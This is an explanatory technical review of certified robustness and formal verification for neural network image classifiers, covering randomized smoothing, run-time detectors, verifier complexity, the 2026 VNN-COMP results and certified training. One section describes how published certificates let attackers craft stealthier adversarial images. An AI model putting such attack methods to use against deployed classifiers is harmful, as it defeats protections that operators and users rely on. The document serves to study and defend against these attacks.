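Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.75 and "dog" a score of 0.25 for every picture, so adding noise doesn't change the scores. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.67 and Φ⁻¹(0.25) is about −0.67, every image gets the same certificate, with a radius of 0.67σ, whether it shows a dog, a cat or pure static.

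Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so this classifier scores poorly on it. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius it could certify. Average certified radius would not reveal the problem if it included wrong answers. A certificate at run time would not reveal it either, because nobody knows the right label then and the user sees only the answer and its radius.

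### What run-time checks can and cannot detect

Mangal and colleagues have an answer for attackers confined to a known radius. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because a point in both would need both labels. If an attack changes the label, the certified radii of the original and altered inputs therefore add up to at most the size of the attack. In the linear example, the radii are 0.24 for the original and 0.16 for the altered input, which add up to exactly the attack size of 0.4. If the label was changed, an altered input with a certified radius of 0.16 must have come from an original at least 0.16 away.

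Mangal and colleagues conclude that any input passing a run-time check at radius ε "is not an adversarial example", meaning that no attack within ε has changed its label. The altered input in the linear example would still pass a check at radius 0.1, because the attacker moved it by 0.4.

Unlike certified accuracy, run-time checks do not depend on later inputs resembling the test set. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* counts this as an advantage, because most attacks work by changing the distribution of inputs. But it warns that an attacker can try to trigger refusals.

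Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed detectors from similar reasoning in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. An attacker with a budget of ε cannot push an input far beyond the decision boundary, so the winning score exceeds the runner-up's by only a small margin. The detector rejects every input whose margin is below a threshold based on ε and the network's Lipschitz constant. In the linear example, where the margin is the absolute value of the score, the ℓ2 threshold is 3.61ε, so at ε = 0.1 the detector would reject any input with a score between −0.36 and 0.36.

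With a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network, the detector provably refuses every successful attack within the radius. For most pretrained networks, the provable constants are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a value near each input, so their proof covers only some attacks. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every successful attack the researchers tried within the radius, and the proof covered 62–82% of those refusals.

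The detectors can also reject many harmless images. At ε = 0.5, one of them rejected 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, or 32.2% after adversarial training of the classifier. On a larger network, with a radius of 0.1, the method caught all tested attacks and rejected 3.6% of unaltered images. A rejection does not show that someone attacked the input, because the method does not distinguish altered inputs from harmless ones near the boundary. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attacks beyond the radius.

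Researchers also disagree about what a certified detector should catch. According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), some aim to catch every input the classifier mislabels, while others aim to catch only inputs whose label differs from the original image's. These aims differ for images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. An attacker who knows the correct label can choose such an image and leave the wrong label unchanged, and a detector that looks for changed labels may miss it.

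### How published certificates can help an attacker

*Position* also argues that publishing certificates can make a system less secure. Its evidence is an attack that Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed to exploit certificates, described in *Et Tu Certifications*. An attacker can use the certificate for an ordinary image to rule out nearby images that would not fool the classifier. Once the attacker has an altered image that does fool it, that image's certificate shows how much closer to the original the attacker can move it while keeping the wrong label.

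This information made the altered images harder to notice, but it did not make attacks succeed more often. In one test on CIFAR-10, the median successful attack had an ℓ2 size of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best standard attack. The success rates were almost equal, at 91% and 92%. On ImageNet, the median fell from 2.05 to 1.14, but the success rate also fell, from 82% to 63%. Each median covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, so the two attacks were not measured on quite the same images.

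The attack found label changes outside the certified radius, where the guarantee does not apply. Cullen and colleagues stress that it therefore did not break any certificate. Its advantage is greater stealth, so it matters most where attackers need to go unnoticed. If Gilmer and colleagues are right that few attackers need to, leaked certificates are less dangerous than they first appear.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential and releasing only the predicted label. Hiding the radius alone is not enough for randomized smoothing, because anyone who has the average scores and the noise level can recalculate it. A determined attacker might still train a substitute network and attack that, though this would take more work. Confidentiality also prevents an operator from showing users a certificate as a reason to trust a prediction.

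### Faults in the mathematics and faults in the presentation

Few of these criticisms dispute a theorem. Gilmer and colleagues reject an assumption about attackers, and the constant classifier is correctly certified under the definition of local robustness. Forged certificates are also consistent with the proofs. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) obtained them for wrong answers by changing inputs by more than the radius, and describes them as mathematically rigorous but not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy.

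Rounding errors, by contrast, can produce a counterexample inside the radius that a program reports. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* searched for such cases, using the computer's own distance calculation to check that each change was within the radius. The search succeeded for more than 50% of random linear classifiers and 15% of the time on an MNIST network. If the certificates were correct, it would never have succeeded. The theorems still hold, since they concern exact arithmetic. A program can keep its reported radius valid by calculating with intervals and rounding their ends outward.

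The objection to the word "guarantee" is about how certificates are presented. *Position* treats users' expectation of "guaranteed" robustness as itself a security risk, and Cullen and colleagues warn of a false sense of security among people unaware of certificates' limits. Some designers of certificates had similar concerns. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) warned that even partial guarantees might lead to premature adoption in self-driving cars and air traffic control. It also cautioned that a robust prediction is not necessarily accurate.

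These predictions about users are plausible, but Cullen and colleagues tested only classifiers, not what people believe about them. More precise wording would remove some of the risk. "This label stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5" is harder to misread than "this prediction is guaranteed robust", although a user would still need to know whether attackers can make changes larger than 0.5.

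The way researchers report results can also make a method look more dependable than it is. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, a 2026 study, compared networks that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Certified robustness varied much more than accuracy did, and the variation was larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods. Networks that scored above average on one test set did not always do so on a second. The study therefore recommends publishing confidence intervals and testing certified networks on large, varied datasets not used in training.

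## Why exact verification is slow

On common networks, a complete verifier's running time can double with every extra neuron it has to consider. The best tools avoid most of this work and now settle many questions in seconds, but they still run out of time on fairly small image classifiers.

### Two cases for every undecided neuron

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. If neurons did nothing else, the scores would be linear in the input, and a verifier could find the worst point in the ball as easily as in the first section's example. But each neuron then applies an activation function to the result. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

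relu(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU has two linear pieces. The neuron is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative. When every neuron stays on one piece, the whole network is linear. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can then check the property efficiently.

Some neurons stay on one piece throughout the ball. A neuron whose z ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 is always active, so the verifier can treat it as linear. If z ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, the neuron is undecided and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. If each combination took a thousandth of a second to check, checking all of them would take about 17 minutes for 20 undecided neurons and about 35 years for 40.

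Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that this growth also occurs in practice, so listing every combination works only for very small networks. Their verifier instead searches for values that would violate the property, at first allowing a neuron's output to disagree with its input. It then corrects these disagreements one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only if repeated corrections fail.

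Katz and colleagues tested this method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Listing every combination could have produced about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, but the search could ignore many of the neurons.

### Why no method is fast on every network

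Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The yes-or-no problem here is whether any input in a given set produces an output in a given set. For robustness, the inputs are the ball and the outputs are all the scores that favour a wrong label. The proof shows that a fast method for this problem would also solve 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions with three terms each, such as:

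(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition. Here, making B true is enough.

To turn a formula into a network, give each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − a. The condition "A or B or C" becomes:

1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up these outputs, and the total equals the number of conditions only if every condition holds.

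This works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three terms in any condition add up to 1.5, so every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does not work. For a small constant t, it computes relu(t − x) + relu(x − 1 + t) and accepts any result between 0 and t. With t = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so the network accepts the fraction. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with:

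relu(0.5 − x) + relu(x − 0.5) − 0.5

The first two terms give the distance from x to 0.5, so the result is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be 0 for every variable repairs the proof.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the evidence for a "yes" answer, without showing that it can always be written compactly. The repaired argument uses a list of the active neurons, which linear programming can check.

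The result applies directly to robustness certificates. In one of Sälzer and Lange's constructions, a network with a single hidden layer represents a 3-SAT formula with v variables. It adds up each input's distance from 0.5 and subtracts a penalty for every condition that fails. With inputs between 0 and 1, its output can reach v/2 only at a solution to the formula. Suppose a classifier labels an input "yes" when this output is below v/2 and "no" otherwise. When every input is 0.5, the output is 0 and the label is "yes". The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around that point contains all the allowed inputs, so the classifier is locally robust there exactly when the formula has no solution. An algorithm that could always decide local robustness quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

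The problem is therefore hard even for shallow networks. It also remains NP-hard with simple weights, when every weight and constant is either zero, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value. However, Sälzer and Lange show that for any fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many instances are much easier. One test in a 2026 competition for verifiers consisted of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. The winning tool solved all of them, often in less than a second each (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

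### Replacing cases with bounds

A verifier can avoid most cases by calculating a limit on the output that holds for all of them at once. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs an upper bound on:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

This is the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1. Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Both ReLUs range from 0 to 1, which gives a loose upper bound of 2. The two neurons cannot both output 1, since one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1, but the intervals do not record that both depend on the same x.

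Linear bounds keep this connection. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies on or above the ReLU curve:

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

From below, relu(z) is at least 0 and at least z. These three lines enclose a triangle, which gives the method its name, the triangle relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, so:

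f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel and the bound is exact. Splitting on the sign of x also gives 1. When x is positive or zero, f(x) = x, and when x is negative, f(x) = −x. Splitting takes two calculations here where the linear bound takes one.

Linear bounds are not always exact. Consider another function on the same range:

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

It is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat, so its maximum is 0.5. Intervals give 1. For a linear upper bound, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU that is being subtracted. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

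g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

Over the whole range, the right-hand side is at most 1 when α = 0 and at most 1.5 when α = 1. The best slope is 0.5, where x cancels and the bound is 0.75. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to split the range at x = 0. When x is negative, both neurons are inactive and g(x) = 0. When x is positive, relu(x) is x, and a slope of 1 for the other neuron gives a bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the true maximum of g.

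α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines these steps. CROWN is a method that replaces each ReLU with lines like those above and works backwards from the output to the input. This produces a single linear function of the input, whose largest value over the ball is easy to calculate. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound.

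If the bound is still inconclusive, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits on an undecided neuron, calculates new bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. A further extension, β-CROWN, uses the condition that defines each case. In the example, the condition "x is positive" halves the range of inputs. A condition on a neuron deep inside a network rarely corresponds to such a simple range, so β-CROWN builds it into the bound with an adjustable weight. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a general-purpose solver that represents each undecided neuron with a 0-or-1 variable.

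The number of splits depends on how close the property is to being false. One linear bound proves that g(x) stays below 0.8, but proving that it stays below 0.6 takes a split. Testing x = 0.5 immediately disproves the claim that g(x) stays below 0.4, so verifiers often run an attack before attempting a proof. In a large network, each split may tighten the bound only slightly, so the slowest inputs tend to be those that are only just robust or only just vulnerable.

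SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the same competition, runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. It proved 54 properties on the ACAS Xu networks, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 139, which gives some idea of how much splitting contributes.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. They run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost.

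The rules limit each benchmark to six hours, so its designers can have many instances with short time limits or a few with long ones. Two benchmarks exceeded six hours in 2026. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six more with 245. Applications included image classifiers, aircraft and power-grid systems, camera motion and malware detection.

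α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Small networks raise this figure. A text benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters supplied 1,080 of the instances, and the tool solved every one. Of the 209 instances it left undecided, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks. The table shows some of its results.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Average time limit | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
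|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 186 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 |
| Image classifiers on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 160 |
| Image classifier on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 177 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 18 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since *Reluplex*. It originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within the limit of about two minutes per instance.

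Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, but only 123 of the 200 for transformers with roughly a two-thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow a change to just one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image. A small enough change leaves most neurons on one piece, however many neurons the network has. The 20 minutes is a time limit rather than a measured running time.

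Transformers pose an additional problem because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply exponential functions, so knowing which ReLUs are active does not make the network linear. α,β-CROWN has an extension that can also split on other functions, but the benchmark's designers still had to keep the models very small, with two or three layers of three attention heads each. These transformers classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The properties to be verified cover ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/255, a single brightness level.

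### How the choice of instances affects the results

Designers often filter the instances, so these success rates do not show how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen image. For the transformers, the designers discarded every image on which a strong attack succeeded and every image that a basic CROWN-like method could easily verify. The 123 proofs therefore come from unusually difficult images, and the tool's rate on the full test set could be quite different.

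The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks also leave out images that basic CROWN can verify. Their designers kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch tools that issue false proofs. SuperSimple proved none of the properties in either benchmark, although it found many of the counterexamples.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that neurons which had stayed on one piece become undecided. This makes the network harder to verify but leaves its outputs the same for every input, so it is exactly as robust as before. α,β-CROWN still decided all 120 instances, but SuperSimple decided only 52. A verifier can therefore fail because of how a network is built, even if the function the network computes is robust.

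Tool developers also know the networks in advance and can tune their settings for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the regular benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning as an aim for future competitions. Someone verifying an unfamiliar network with default settings may get considerably worse results.

### The machine time behind a full evaluation

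A separate experiment in the competition report measured verification on complete test sets. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose certified training should make them easier to verify. The experiment covered 10,000 properties per network and limited each attempt to 1,000 seconds.

| Training images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
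|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 132 (1.32%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 236 (2.36%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 401 (4.01%) |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ended without an answer. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 832 hours of machine time, or nearly 35 days. The wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 accounted for 398 of those hours. These figures exclude the time spent on properties the tool decided. Running several machines in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

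Unanswered questions also make the evaluation less informative. For the wide network at 2/255, certified accuracy could understate true robust accuracy by up to 14.33 percentage points. A longer time limit might narrow this gap, but nobody can predict by how much, because an unfinished search may be nearly finished or have most of its cases left.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger radius, 8/255, had far fewer undecided properties, although a larger ball normally leaves more neurons undecided. A likely reason is that training for a larger radius more strongly favors networks that are easy to bound. Those networks also classify far fewer unaltered images correctly.

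Kaulen chose 60 of these properties for the competition, ranging from some that had taken less than ten seconds to others that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38 and the next best tool decided 33. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. Run-time certification is even more demanding because the system must wait for the proof before acting. A six-minute limit might suit a medical scan that a doctor will read the next day, but not images from a car's camera.

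### When verifiers give wrong answers

A verifier's method may be sound even when the program that implements it has bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the regular track received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. These totals include errors other than false proofs. Agate's developer traced many of its penalties to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

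Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proofs are much harder to check. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it is valid and the proof otherwise. A false proof therefore earns full points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

SobolBox shows how large this loophole is. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if no output it finds violates that property. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The properties may well be true, but the search does not prove them because it can miss the worst input. SobolBox still reported 204 proofs that nobody contradicted and received only two penalties.

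The vision transformer benchmark has the same weakness. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Without a separate check, nobody can tell whether the 77 additional proofs are correct or contain mistakes that no other tool could expose.

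Two other benchmarks test for false proofs more directly. One uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas, for which the correct answers are known, and SuperSimple received 14 penalties on it. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these, more than any other tool, but it also received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark. No tool established the right answer to that instance, so the mistake was probably an invalid counterexample and not a false proof. The 150-point penalty put α,β-CROWN behind a tool that had found 39.

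Rounding can make it unclear what counts as a counterexample. To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirements by a tiny amount. Under that policy, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required range by 0.0001 or less, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because another computer might add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different output.

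A verifier could also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so the user would need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the tool in second place, over two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its creators say may be new.

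Vibecheck decided 3,108 regular instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and received no penalties. Building a competitive verifier therefore no longer takes a specialist team years, at least when published methods and a large set of test problems are available. Bak has long experience in the field and helps to organise the competition, so the result does not show what a beginner could achieve with the same agent.

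The lack of penalties is good evidence against common bugs, but it does not establish that all of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs are correct. The same would be true of a tool written by people. Checkable proofs would be especially useful here because no one would have to read or trust the agent's code.

### The gap to networks in everyday use

Exact verification has worked on networks with millions of parameters, and on VGG-16 for some properties, but many models in use in 2026 are far larger. The smallest model in the original vision transformer paper, from 2020, has 86 million parameters, about 1,200 times as many as the transformers in the competition, which α,β-CROWN could not fully verify. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

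Even very large networks can have certificates. The billion-parameter networks of Hu and colleagues have them because their layers limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes, so there is no need to split neurons into cases. Developers have to choose such a design before training, so it doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

For existing networks that are too large to analyse exactly, some tools use sampling. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a verifier that offers both exact and probabilistic analysis. They note that the computation needed for exact analysis can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, and they use sampling for problems such as labelling every pixel in a lung X-ray. The probabilistic method runs the network on many inputs from the chosen set and calculates a range that should contain the output for a new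 random input with a stated probability. Its running time depends on how long the network takes to run, whatever the network's design. But a guarantee about random inputs allows rare exceptions, which an attacker can search for.

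## What faster certificates give up

Exact search is slow partly because the verifier must handle any network it is given. Three faster approaches change the classifier instead. Certified training adjusts a network's weights until simple bounds are enough to prove robustness. Lipschitz-bounded networks use only layers that cannot amplify a change to the input. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with its most common answer on noisy copies of the input. All three usually make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

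### How interval bounds enter the training loss

Most certified training uses interval bounds, the cheapest kind. Suppose each number entering a layer lies within r of some centre c. If the layer computes Wx + b, its outputs have these limits:

centre: Wc + b

half-width: |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one for an ordinary prediction, so it is fast enough to run on every training image.

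At the last layer, the intervals give a lower bound on the margin between the correct label's score and each wrong label's score. Certified training calculates the loss as if each margin equaled its lower bound. The loss grows as margins shrink, so this loss is at least as large as the loss at the worst point in the ball.

For two labels and a margin m, a standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose an unaltered image has a margin of 2 (a loss of 0.13), an attack finds a point with a margin of 0.5 (a loss of 0.47), and the interval bound on the margin is −1.5 (a loss of 1.70). The loss at the true worst point lies between 0.47 and 1.70. If training raises the interval bound above zero, the network is provably robust at that image.

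### Why easy bounds restrict the network

Interval bounds are exact for a single layer but can become loose when a later layer recombines its inputs. For example, suppose a network has two hidden values, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and outputs their sum. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is 2x₁. If each input can vary by ε, the output can vary by 2ε. Interval bounds allow each hidden value to vary by 2ε, so they give 4ε for the output.

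In a two-layer linear network, the effect of each path from an input to an output is the product of its weights. The bound is exact only if all paths between the same input and output have effects of the same sign, so that none cancel. Such a network cannot use one path to correct another, which rules out many useful combinations of features.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) derives the necessary and sufficient conditions for interval bounds to be exact in deep linear networks. It finds that these conditions constrain the weights strongly and offers this as an explanation for the loss of accuracy. Before training, the bounds are looser in wider or deeper networks. Training on interval bounds tightens them, and experiments showed the same pattern in ReLU networks.

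Training on tighter bounds has usually given worse results, even though a tighter bound should in principle restrict the network less. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, attribute this to tighter bounds being harder to optimise. Even interval training can be unstable, so developers usually start with a perturbation radius of zero and increase it gradually.

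### Mixing attacks with bounds

MTL-IBP, the method behind the certified networks in the 2026 verification competition, relaxes the restriction by combining two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss at the point an attack finds) + α × (loss from interval bounds)

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. In the example above, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.49 and α = 0.5 gives 1.09. The combined loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier still has to check the finished network.

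The best value of α depends on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and with α around 0.5 at 8/255. A small α leaves the interval bounds loose, but branch and bound can often complete the proof when the radius is small. At larger radii, branch and bound is less effective, so training has to make the bounds tighter.

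A larger α therefore lowers accuracy but shortens verification. At 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 34.61% of test images for a network with α = 0.5. The best MTL-IBP result with a complete verifier was only slightly higher, at 35.44%. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying a selection of MTL-IBP networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

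De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound to estimate the true worst-case loss, and found that the training loss closest to this estimate did not give the best results. At 2/255 the best networks came from a training loss above the estimate, and at 8/255 from one below it. Developers therefore have to find α by trial and error.

### How accurate the certified networks are

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the six MTL-IBP networks whose verification times appear in the previous section:

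| Training images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% |

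Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Leino. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by more than 11 points at a radius of two brightness levels and by nearly 38 points at eight. At the larger radius, the standard-width network is both correct and certified on only about a third of the test images.

The results do not show whether the wide network at 2/255 is more robust than the narrower one. The wide network looks less robust, but this may only reflect the verifier's time limit. If every undecided property turned out to be true, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%.

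The loss of accuracy is much smaller on simple images. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that on MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, interval training gave 98.87% accuracy on unaltered digits and 98.26% certified accuracy. Adversarial training was 0.6 points more accurate on unaltered digits, at 99.47%, and reached 98.97% under attack. But its certified accuracy was effectively zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

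Progress has been uneven. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reported 70.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 50.02% certified accuracy. The standard-width network in the table improves on these figures by 13 and 16 points, respectively. At 8/255, an interval-trained network from 2021 already had 34.97% certified accuracy, half a point less than the network in the table, although its accuracy on unaltered images was about eight points lower.

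Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has stalled. They tuned four methods equally carefully and compared the whole range of trade-offs each could achieve. At that radius, plain interval training was still among the best choices for developers who prioritize ordinary accuracy. At smaller radii, the newer methods were clearly better.

SortNet, a different type of network whose design limits how fast its scores can change with ℓ∞ distance, does better at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues cite results in which it reached 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy. At 2/255 it was well behind, with 56.94% certified and 67.72% ordinary accuracy. On larger image collections, all of these methods certify only a small minority of images. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues' best network had 13.30% certified and 22.73% ordinary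 accuracy at a radius of 1/255.

Published figures are probably somewhat too high because researchers often choose training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on a separate validation set, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop may have come from setting aside a fifth of the training images for validation.

Certified training can also reduce robustness against actual attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that tuning a network for tight interval bounds could greatly lower its accuracy under attack compared with adversarial training alone. But the same kind of combined loss could improve that accuracy when tuned for it. The harm came from tuning for tight bounds, so a developer who doesn't need proofs may still benefit from a small interval term.

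### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-bounded networks replace intervals and search with a bound on how much the scores can change. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

If the highest score changes by u and another score by v, the gap between them shrinks by at most |u| + |v|. This sum is at most √2 × √(u² + v²), and √(u² + v²) is at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖₂, and the label cannot change at any distance below:

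r = M / (√2 × L)

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49. Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms, which replaces √2 with a different factor, such as 2 for ℓ∞ inputs and scores.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten does not increase its certified radius, because the Lipschitz constant L also becomes ten times larger. Training has to move the decision boundary away from the images. One suitable loss is zero when the correct label's score exceeds every other score by at least √2 × Lε, where ε is the target radius, and otherwise equals the amount by which the margin falls short. A network trained without such a loss still gets valid certificates, but their radii may be close to zero.

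Calculating L exactly is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so developers multiply the constants of the individual layers. The product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. For ten such pairs the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a millionth of what the exact constant would give.

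### Restrictions on the layers

Orthogonal matrices solve this problem, because any number of them in a row has a constant of exactly 1. But ordinary training updates don't keep the matrices orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the loss keeps them only approximately orthogonal, so the bound is no longer strict. Other methods pass each matrix through a formula that makes it orthogonal, which adds computation to every training step. Hu and colleagues instead use an update that keeps the matrices very nearly orthogonal and requires at most five extra matrix multiplications. They correct the remaining error after each pass through the training data.

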